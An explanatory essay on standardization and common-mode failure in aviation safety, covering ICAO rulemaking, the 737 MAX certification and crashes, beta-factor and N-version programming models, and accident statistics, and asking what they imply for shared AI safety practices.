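# Standardization and common-mode failure in aviation safety, and which pattern fits AI

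## How airline safety is standardized, and what a common-mode failure is

In aviation safety, standardization means that many organizations adopt the same practice, rule, equipment or design. Airlines in almost every country train their pilots to similar syllabuses, work from similar checklists and fly aircraft from a small number of manufacturers. Flying became far safer during the decades when standardization spread, and people who want to make other industries safer often cite aviation as the model.

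Standardization also means that a mistake in something everyone uses is repeated everywhere. This can lead to a common-mode failure, in which several systems or safeguards fail for the same reason, so one does not protect against the failure of another. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft with the same new design crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The aircraft belonged to different airlines on different continents. Companies that develop AI face the same trade-off if they adopt the same safety practices, and it is hard to say whether aviation's successes or its common-mode failures apply to them without first distinguishing the different meanings of "standardization".

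### Four things that airlines can share

A shared practice is a way of working that many operators use. Examples are incident reporting schemes, checklists (which date from the 1930s) and crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information, speak up and divide work. People carry out these practices, and each airline adapts them to its own routes and crews, so two airlines that both use checklists may not use the same ones.

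Regulators can share a rule without making all aircraft alike, because a rule normally sets a minimum and leaves open how to reach it. Airbus and Boeing, for example, can meet the same airworthiness requirement with quite different flight-control software.

A shared design can produce a common-mode failure. The design may be an aircraft type, a component or a piece of software that many operators use unchanged. The copies are meant to be exact, so a mistake in the drawing or the code is in all of them. Even two aircraft types that look nothing alike may carry the same supplier's sensor or engine, and they then share any flaw in its design.

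Finally, airlines can share an assessor, such as a regulator, test laboratory or auditor, who judges whether a design or an operator is good enough. If a hundred airlines rely on one authority's approval of an aircraft, any flaw the authority missed affects all hundred, however good their own training is. In practice, airlines can share one of these things without sharing the others. Two airlines can follow identical rules but have no aircraft type in common, or fly identical aircraft but train their crews very differently.

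### How a rule becomes common to the world

The common rules of civil aviation rest on a treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually known as the Chicago Convention. Delegates signed it on 7 December 1944, and it entered into force on 4 April 1947. In Article 37, states agree to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in regulations, standards and procedures wherever uniformity helps air navigation (United Nations, 1948). The article covers subjects including rules of the air, pilot licensing, airworthiness, log books and accident investigation. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to write the standards.

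Technical panels work on a proposed standard, and the Air Navigation Commission, a body of experts nominated by states, sends its recommendation to the Council, ICAO's governing body. The Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. The Council now has 36 members and ICAO has 193, so 24 votes are enough to set a standard for the world and 97 objections are needed to block it. ICAO says adoption usually takes about two years from the first proposal. It manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures this way.

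An ICAO standard does not bind an airline until a national regulator writes it into national rules. The airline then writes the rule into its manuals and training, and the regulator inspects the airline. ICAO describes interpreting and implementing the standards as a sovereign responsibility of each state. A state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, and the Council then informs the other states. Panama went further and signed the treaty with the reservation that it took the technical annexes only as recommendations. One reason states still conform is Article 33, which requires them to recognize one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them equal or exceed ICAO's minimum. If a state falls below the minimum, its airlines lose that guarantee.

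ICAO audits how well states implement the common rules. Its auditors ask each state a standard set of questions about its laws, staff, inspections and so on, then give it a score for "effective implementation", which drops with every requirement the state cannot show it meets. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for its audit activities from 2022 to 2024. The average was 56.05 per cent for accident investigation and 57.14 per cent for the ability to resolve known safety problems. These scores show that the rules are much more uniform on paper than in their enforcement, though they cover only the states ICAO examined in those three years and measure government oversight, not how well airlines fly.

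### How one design reaches many airlines

Aircraft designs spread by a different route. The 737-8, the first 737 MAX model, went through every step between 2012 and 2019.

A manufacturer must first obtain a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design and covers every aircraft built to it. For Boeing the regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer presents the project and applies for the certificate. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, including special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not cover. Next the manufacturer plans which tests, analyses or inspections will demonstrate compliance with each regulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. The manufacturer builds prototypes while the FAA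 audits the factory's quality system, and both then inspect the prototypes and test them on the ground and in the air. If the results confirm that the design complies, the FAA issues the type certificate and then a production certificate.

A production certificate lets its holder build duplicates of an approved design and, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, obtain an airworthiness certificate for each "without further showing". The regulator therefore examines the design once. Inspectors can still find errors in how an aircraft was built, but they will pass a well-built copy of a design that is itself mistaken.

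The 737 MAX went through a shorter certification process than an all-new aircraft. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing applied for an amended type certificate based on the previous generation. The FAA says amending a certificate typically takes three to five years, compared with five to nine for certifying a new type. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA granted the certificate on 8 March 2017.

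Regulators delegate much of the checking to people outside the agency, often the manufacturer's own employees, who determine whether a design meets the rules. This is called delegated certification. The US statute, as published on govinfo, allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing and inspection to a qualified private person, subject to the FAA's supervision and review. The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* describes the Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which the agency has granted this authority to whole companies since 2005. Each company maintains a unit of people who act for the FAA. A later section of the statute allows them to be the company's employees, contractors or consultants, or to work for one of its suppliers.

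The FAA delegates mostly because it has too few people and because a manufacturer's engineers know their own product better. Its certification service has some 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly every kind of civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the United States. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that regulators worldwide delegate for the same reasons, though it is very critical of how delegation worked at Boeing. The FAA insists that it has never let companies certify themselves, and that may be right as a description of who holds the authority. But the designer's check and the regulator's check are supposed to be two safeguards, and they provide less protection than two independent checks to the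 extent that the same people, with the same assumptions and the same employer, perform both.

Under the Chicago Convention, every aircraft on international flights needs an airworthiness certificate from the state where it is registered, so a regulator whose airlines import a design must satisfy itself about that design even after the manufacturer's home regulator has approved it. Regulators seldom repeat all the tests. They review the first authority's findings in as much depth as they choose, and the FAA works with them on the review. Foreign approval mattered for the MAX from its first day of passenger service, which was with Malindo Air of Malaysia in May 2017. Such an approval is a second opinion only to the extent that the second regulator examined the design for itself.

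On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea thirteen minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The state where an accident happens leads the investigation, and Indonesia's investigators published their final report on 25 October 2019. Investigators can only recommend changes to aircraft. Regulators can require them by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of a type. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the online US federal code, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design probably have or will develop the same problem, so a defect peculiar to one airframe does not qualify.

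The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* lays out the steps for correcting a defect. The manufacturer must report any failure or defect it learns of and develop the correction. An FAA review board decides whether the condition is unsafe. The agency then normally publishes a proposal and takes comments, but if the danger is imminent it can send an emergency directive to owners and operators of American-registered aircraft that takes effect immediately. The operator is responsible for complying and breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft without doing so. Other countries' regulators issue their own orders, and the FAA's directives on imported aircraft usually follow a finding by the foreign authority that oversees them. Regulators thus rely on one another for corrections as they do for approvals.

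A real advantage of a shared design is that one accident can lead to repairs on every copy, including those at airlines that have never had trouble, but only if somebody understands the fault in time. The FAA issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, but an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Indonesian report came out more than seven months later.

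### Common-mode failure and independence

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so its occupants are in grave danger only if both stop. The second engine is useful to the extent that the two fail independently. Systems fail independently when the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of a plane's two engines stops on one flight in 100,000. If the engines fail independently, both stop on one flight in ten billion (100,000 × 100,000). Now suppose that contaminated fuel causes one stoppage in ten, and that both engines burn fuel from the same delivery. Bad fuel alone then stops both engines on one flight in a million, ten thousand times as often. Someone who kept records only on single engines would have little warning, because each engine still stops on one flight in 100,000, and nine times in ten the cause is something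 other than fuel.

A third engine would not help, because it would burn the same fuel. Removing every mechanical fault would hardly change how often both engines stop. The airline has to address the common cause, for instance by testing the fuel before departure. Another remedy is design diversity, which means deliberately building redundant systems differently so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all. This only helps if the systems differ in the part that would otherwise fail in common. Two engines of different makes would not share a software error, but bad fuel would still stop both.

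When airlines fly the same aircraft type, a design flaw can affect the whole fleet at once. What would have been one airline's problem becomes a problem for every airline that flies the type, and regulators who discover the flaw may have to ground all of those aircraft. This differs from a common-mode failure within a single aircraft, where one cause disables both a system and its backup. Lion Air's aircraft was never a backup for Ethiopian's, so passengers on one airline did not lose a backup because the other flew the same type.

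### The question for AI

If many AI developers adopt the same safety practices, each may become less likely to fail, but they may also fail for the same reason. Both effects can occur at once, the first reducing risk and the second increasing it.

Suppose five developers each test a new model for some dangerous capability, using separate tests that each miss it one time in ten. They then agree on a single better test, which misses it one time in twenty. The average number of developers who miss the capability falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25. But the chance that all five miss it together rises to one in twenty, from one in 100,000 if the errors of the separate tests were independent. The common test is better if each miss does its own limited damage, but separate tests may be safer if one developer's discovery would have alerted the other four, or if five simultaneous failures are much worse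 than five scattered ones. The figure of one in 100,000 is also a best case, because developers who read the same papers and hire from the same laboratories are unlikely to make independent errors, even when they do not coordinate.

The same tension arises with assessors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety claims, so that the public need not rely on companies "checking their own homework". They want auditors to be independent, meaning free from commercial and political influence. This differs from the independence of the two engines. An auditor with no financial ties can still apply the same mistaken test to every developer, and would then make the same errors about each. The proposal leaves some room for variety, because audits would follow a standardized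 process but auditors would choose their own specific methods.

The claims that aviation shows standardization works and that the 737 MAX shows standardization spreads failure can both be true, because they may be about different shared things. People who make the first claim usually have in mind practices and rules, such as checklists, crew training and incident reporting. The second claim is about a design and an assessor whose findings other regulators relied on.

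Shared practices are harder to distinguish from shared components in AI than in airlines. Two airlines with a checklist policy share a practice, and their crews can notice when a checklist does not suit the situation. Two AI developers who run the same automated test suite also share a practice, but the suite is software that both use unchanged, so it is more like a component from one supplier installed in two aircraft types.

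## Models and experiments on failures that coincide

Correlation between failures can make an industry safer or more dangerous, depending on what counts as a disaster. A single failure anywhere may be enough to cause one, or several safeguards may have to fail together. In other cases, people survive a failure and repair its cause before the next one.

### When any single failure is a disaster

Suppose ten AI developers each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If their failures are perfectly correlated, either all ten fail or none does, so the chance is 5 per cent. The expected number of failures is 0.5 in both cases (10 × 0.05). Correlation makes failures happen on fewer occasions but more of them at once, which is an improvement for anyone who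 cares only whether there is at least one catastrophe.

Suppose a common practice then cuts each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 2 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 18 per cent if failures are independent and to 2 per cent if they are perfectly correlated. It also falls at any fixed correlation in between, and it falls further if the practice makes failures more correlated.

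This reasoning assumes that ten simultaneous catastrophes are no worse than one. If the harms simply add up, as they mostly do with airline accidents, only the expected number of failures matters, not whether they are correlated. But if ten failures at once would overwhelm responders, correlation is harmful even though it makes a failure-free year more likely.

### When every safeguard has to fail

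Correlation has the opposite effect where safeguards back each other up. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. Each of two safeguards fails with probability p. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that disable both at once, and the rest comes from causes that strike each one separately. The chance that both fail is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

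The term βp is the probability that a common cause makes both safeguards fail, and the squared term is the probability that they both fail from separate causes. The formula gives p² when β is zero, because the safeguards are then independent, and p when β is one, because the second safeguard then adds nothing.

If, again as an illustration, p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.005 and coincidence about 0.002, so both safeguards fail with a probability of about 0.007, compared with 0.0025 if they were independent. If standardization then lowers p to 0.02 but raises β to 0.5, the common cause contributes 0.01 and coincidence only 0.0001, for a total of about 0.010. Each safeguard is now less than half as likely to fail, but both are over 40 per cent more likely to fail together. With p at 0.02, a joint failure is more likely than it was originally once β passes about 0.34.

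A rise in β is not always bad, however. In the example, the absolute chance of a common failure, βp, doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, as it might if one shared design with a new flaw replaced two different safeguards. Suppose instead that better training removes two thirds of the separate failures and does not affect the common ones. Then p is again 0.02, and β rises to 0.25 only because there are fewer separate failures, so the pair is safer than before.

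| Illustrative case | p | β | At least one of ten developers fails | Both of two safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before standardization | 0.05 | 0.10 | 37% | 0.7% |
| After, with a new shared flaw | 0.02 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.0% |
| After, with only separate failures removed | 0.02 | 0.25 | 14% | 0.5% |

The column for ten developers uses the same model, with a common cause that affects all ten or none. Both kinds of standardization help in this case, and the kind with the new shared flaw helps more.

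A third safeguard adds little, just as a third engine would not help against bad fuel. With p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, it lowers the chance of total failure from 0.007 to 0.0051, and adding more safeguards cannot bring it below 0.005. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), which examines how far AI alignment techniques share weaknesses, gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the beta-factor model, if just 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause common to all ten, the chance of total failure is about one in a thousand, ten million times the figure for independence.

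### When a first failure leads to a repair

People have a chance to learn from failures that happen one at a time, over months of use. Suppose ten airlines each fly 10,000 flights a month, and every aircraft design has one hidden flaw that causes an accident on one flight in 100,000. If the airlines fly ten different designs, people find and fix each flaw only after it causes an accident, so ten accidents happen. If they all fly the same design, the first accident exposes the only flaw, and repairing every aircraft prevents the other nine.

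Repairs take time, and the second 737 MAX crash happened before the flaw behind the first had been repaired. If the airlines keep flying for five months between an accident and the repair, then with a shared design they fly another 500,000 flights and can expect five more accidents, or six in all. With separate designs, each of the ten airlines waits five months for its own repair and can expect another half an accident, for a total of fifteen. The delay adds five accidents in both cases, so the shared design still leads to nine fewer. If regulators ground a type immediately after its first accident, the total is one accident with the shared design and ten with separate designs.

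Sharing loses this advantage if investigators misread the first accident, if the flaw affects every copy at once (as a software error triggered by a particular date would), or if the first failure is so large that nobody can repair anything afterwards.

### Why programs fail together when their authors never meet

The beta-factor model requires a value for β but doesn't explain why β would be above zero. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) found a reason for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where engineers can often treat failures as independent because parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, but fails when it receives an input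 that its author handled wrongly.

Many different programmers could have written a given program. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of them whose version would fail on x. A randomly chosen version therefore fails on x with probability θ(x), and it fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E θ, the average difficulty.

Now choose a second programmer who has no contact with the first. On a given input x the two versions do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² across inputs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, and therefore

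P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (E θ)² + Var θ.

The term (E θ)² is what an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never copied each other or shared a teacher.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.26, not 0.25.

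The gap is much wider when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. In one hypothetical population of versions from Eckhardt and Lee, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and one version in ten fails on the hardest inputs. The average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. But when one version fails, the chance that a second also fails is about 3 per cent, because the first failure is a sign that the input was hard. If failures were independent, five voting versions would be enough to push the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion. Under the model, it takes seventeen. Adding versions can even do harm, since each additional pair makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where more than half the population fails.

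Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use deliberately different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for people using method A and another for people using method B. The same steps give

P(both fail) = E θ_A × E θ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Programs written by method A fail on 2 per cent of the geometry inputs and none of the timing inputs, and programs written by method B do the reverse. Each fails on 1 per cent of inputs overall. Two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together on one input in 10,000, and two programs written by method A would do so on two in 10,000.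 A pair with one program from each method would never fail together, so it would be more reliable than the independent pair.

That is the theoretical case for design diversity, but the benefit depends on the methods having different difficulties. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) think the covariance between these difficulties is probably not negative in practice. Even then, they note, the worst case is the Eckhardt and Lee result.

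Popov and Littlewood also allowed the versions to improve through testing, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. In back-to-back testing, for example, testers run the versions against each other and investigate when they disagree, so they miss any fault that makes both versions fail in the same way. A shared set of tests has a similar effect, because every version ends up correct on the inputs in the set and keeps its faults elsewhere. If the testers repair what they find without adding new faults, two versions tested on the same set are no more likely to fail together than they were before testing. On average, though, they are at least as likely to fail together as two versions given separately chosen tests of the same quality.

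### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in real programs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. The program had to check a set of radar points against fifteen conditions, most of them geometrical, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

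The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work. They accepted a program once it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs, compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

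Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed together, so contact between classmates does not explain the coincidences. One program from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, when chance would have produced about two such cases. About half the faults the experimenters found were in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line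 when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson think the programmers misunderstood the same pieces of mathematics. They do not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the people who proposed N-version programming, criticized the experiment for years, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length.

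Much of the criticism was that students had written small programs casually, with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students' own testing, and that the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. Programs in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27 per cent, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The Pascal program from UCLA's later study was also tiny by industrial standards, at about 1,300 lines.

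The critics also said they had obtained different results. In that later UCLA study, six teams made 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical. That count does not show whether the programs failed independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether failures coincided. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The best evidence in the reply is a separate NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The group that analysed it, which included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

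Another objection was that Knight and Leveson had counted too many failures, because a vote goes wrong only if the faulty programs give the same wrong answer. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, and that voting separately on each result had not changed their findings. Who is right depends on what happens after the programs disagree. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310, which Knight and Leveson had described in their original paper, runs two different programs side by side and disconnects if their outputs stay too far apart. The crew can land without it, so a detected disagreement is safe there, but it would not be in a system that has to keep working.

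The concern about students and small programs remains reasonable, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. They did not dismiss voting, which greatly reduced failures in their experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about four inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. Groups of independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed on roughly one in a million.

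### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, which ran 23 models. Each combination of tool and model wrote one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

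On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the one in 1986, but many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, this was true of 55 per cent of those from different tools and 65 per cent of those from the same tool. Using different programming languages was no more effective than using different tools, since 55 per cent of those pairs also had identical failures.

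Most of these failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on this check, and the failures were concentrated in two of them. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle will contain them, so the program can wrongly report that they do not fit. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle check is one of the hard places, since its requirement is clear enough. An ambiguity about how to measure angles explains a smaller group of failures.

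Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their figures also support a more modest reading, because one bad program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the pool's total, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 44 per cent of single programs failed at least once, compared with 32 per cent of the voting groups.

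The study covers one problem, with one attempt per combination, so another run would give different counts. Ron and colleagues also list shared training data as a possible confounder, since the specification has been public since the 1980s and models may have learned from the same discussions of it. This would weaken a test of whether independent work leads to the same mistakes. It matters less when testing whether products from different AI companies fail independently, because the products people ordinarily use are also trained on overlapping data.

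Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the covariance formula to the case where one AI system writes code and another checks it. The chance that a flaw escapes is the writer's error rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate, plus a covariance that is positive if the checker tends to miss the kinds of flaw the writer tends to make. Ghanem proposes to measure this by comparing how often the checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Two companies with no financial or managerial connection could still do badly on this measure if both license the same model. According to Ghanem, nobody has yet directly tested the hypothesis that AI systems that build, defend and attack software will all fail together.

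### Different computers on one aircraft

Modern airliners depend on redundant software for flight control. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's commands and send them to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that these systems on Airbus aircraft and the Boeing 777 must meet a requirement that no catastrophic failure be expected during the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers usually translate this as a catastrophic failure probability of one in a billion per hour of flight.

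A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show by testing that a system fails only once in that time. It also cannot test two versions to a lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities, because that assumes the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such high levels of reliability. Confirming that two versions fail together only once in a billion hours would take about as long as testing the finished system.

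Manufacturers therefore build differences into the design without knowing exactly how much this helps. On the A320, Airbus divided control of pitch and roll between two types of computer, built by different companies around different processors. Within each computer, one channel commands the control surfaces and another, running different software, monitors the commands. If one type of computer has a design fault, the other can keep the aircraft under control. If both types fail, the pilots can still move the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer mechanically.

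The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processors from different manufacturers. All nine processors run software from the same source code, but Boeing used different compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. This protects the aircraft against a faulty processor or compiler, but not against an error in the source code. To guard against such errors, Boeing relied on checking one program thoroughly and on a simpler direct mode that bypasses the three computers. The A320's separately written software offers some protection against coding errors, but errors in the requirements common to its computers could still affect them all.

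Littlewood and colleagues find clear evidence that this kind of diversity makes a system more reliable than a single version, but no agreement about how much more. Certification engineers therefore spend more effort looking for common causes than estimating β.

Engineers usually begin with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a catastrophic event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where two items must both fail, the calculated probability is low only if they fail independently. In a common-mode analysis, the engineers have to justify that assumption. They check whether the two items share a specification, software, a type of component, a factory, a power supply or a maintenance procedure in which one mechanic could make the same error twice. They also check whether a leak or fire in any zone of the aircraft could reach both items, and trace the damage from outside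 events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre. If they find a common cause, they can move the items apart, replace one with something different, or add another protection.

Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. They thought software engineers needed an equivalent of the hardware analysis of such failures, because programmers working separately do not produce enough diversity by chance.

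In common-mode analysis, engineers can examine only the common causes they think of, and they look less thoroughly when they expect a failure to be less serious. If a manufacturer judges that losing a function would be less than catastrophic, the function may be allowed to depend on one sensor, as the function behind the 737 MAX crashes did. The analysis also covers only causes that could defeat a system and its backup on one aircraft, so a design can pass and still have a flaw that grounds the whole fleet.

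## Accident rates over time and across countries and airlines

Accident records include crashes caused by shared flaws, so if the accident rate falls, whatever made flying safer must have outweighed any harm from those flaws. It is much harder to work out how much of the improvement came from standardization.

### Half a century of falling death rates

*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the long-term trend in deaths per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide. MIT News reports the results, including those from Barnett's earlier papers, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

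| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has fallen to about 1/39 of its level in the first period, roughly halving every ten years. The last improvement looks smaller partly because the last period covers only five years.

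Barnett prefers this measure because it gives the figure passengers might want to know, their chance of dying on a given flight. Deaths per mile would make airlines that fly long distances look safer, since most of the danger is near the ground. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reproduces Boeing figures for 2002–2011 showing that takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6 per cent of a ninety-minute flight but account for 51 per cent of fatal accidents.

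The figures include deliberate attacks, so a drop in bombings would improve them even if airlines flew as before. They exclude deaths from infections caught on board. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate separately that Covid-19 transmission on aircraft caused about 4,760 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022.

Airlines came to share more rules, training methods and aircraft types over this half-century, and common-mode failures did not cancel the safety gains. But jet engines, flight simulators, better weather forecasts and international audits spread in the same decades, and a single worldwide trend is not enough to separate the effects of all these changes. It also cannot show whether a more varied industry would have done better or worse.

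### Two counts of the same year

ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents more than 370 airlines, both found that accidents fell and deaths rose in 2025, but they disagree about whether fatal accidents became more common. IATA published its figures in March 2026, and ICAO published its own in July.

| | ICAO 2024 | ICAO 2025 | IATA 2024 | IATA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
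| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

ICAO and IATA both leave out small aircraft, but ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charter, cargo and repositioning flights. This probably explains why IATA counts more fatal accidents for 2025. It counts fewer accidents overall because it includes an event only if someone died or the damage was serious, meaning that repairs cost more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's value, whichever is less. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) uses the definition in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under which a serious injury is enough. If turbulence breaks a passenger's leg, ICAO would count an accident and IATA would not. The death tolls differ too, because IATA's 394 covers only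 people on board, not the 35 others killed on the ground or in other aircraft.

One crash caused 67 per cent of the deaths ICAO counted in 2025, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026). On 12 June, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Without that crash, ICAO would have counted 127 deaths, fewer than half as many as in 2024. Investigators had not finished investigating it by July 2026, so it is not yet evidence for or against shared designs.

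IATA also calculates a "fatality risk" that ignores the size of the aircraft. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one, an accident that kills half of them counts as a half, and IATA divides the sum by the number of flights. The risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, which is equivalent to going from about two accidents that killed everyone on board to between six and seven. The Air India crash added at most one to that total, so 2025 was a worse year by this measure even without it.

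Death rates in aviation vary so much from year to year that comparing two single years can be misleading. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2018) gives a rate of 12.2 deaths per billion passengers for 2017, and ICAO's rate for 2025 was 78, about six times as high. But the 2025 rate was close to normal for recent years, since Barnett and Reig Torra's average for 2018–2022 works out at about 73 per billion. Deaths also rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* (2025).

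IATA's five-year averages are steadier and suggest that progress on accidents in general has slowed. The average rate fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 1.26 in 2017–2021, and has stayed between 1.25 and 1.31 since. IATA notes that its $1 million threshold has not risen with prices since 2005, so the count now includes milder accidents, which hide some of the improvement. The fatal accident rate, which inflation does not affect, fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

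### Countries that enforce the common rules

Almost every country has the same ICAO standards on paper, but their airlines' safety records differ greatly. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China and Japan, and the second includes India, Brazil, Thailand and South Africa. In 2018–2022, both groups had about one death per 80 million boardings. The remaining countries had 36.5 times the death rate of the first group, or about one death per 2.2 million boardings.

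The size of this gap is uncertain. The two safer groups had only seven fatal accidents between them, and one crash in China caused 123 of their 153 passenger deaths, so one more like it would have nearly doubled their death rate. MIT News says the groups are based on countries' safety records. Sorting countries by their results creates some of the difference between the groups, because countries that were merely lucky go into the safer groups.

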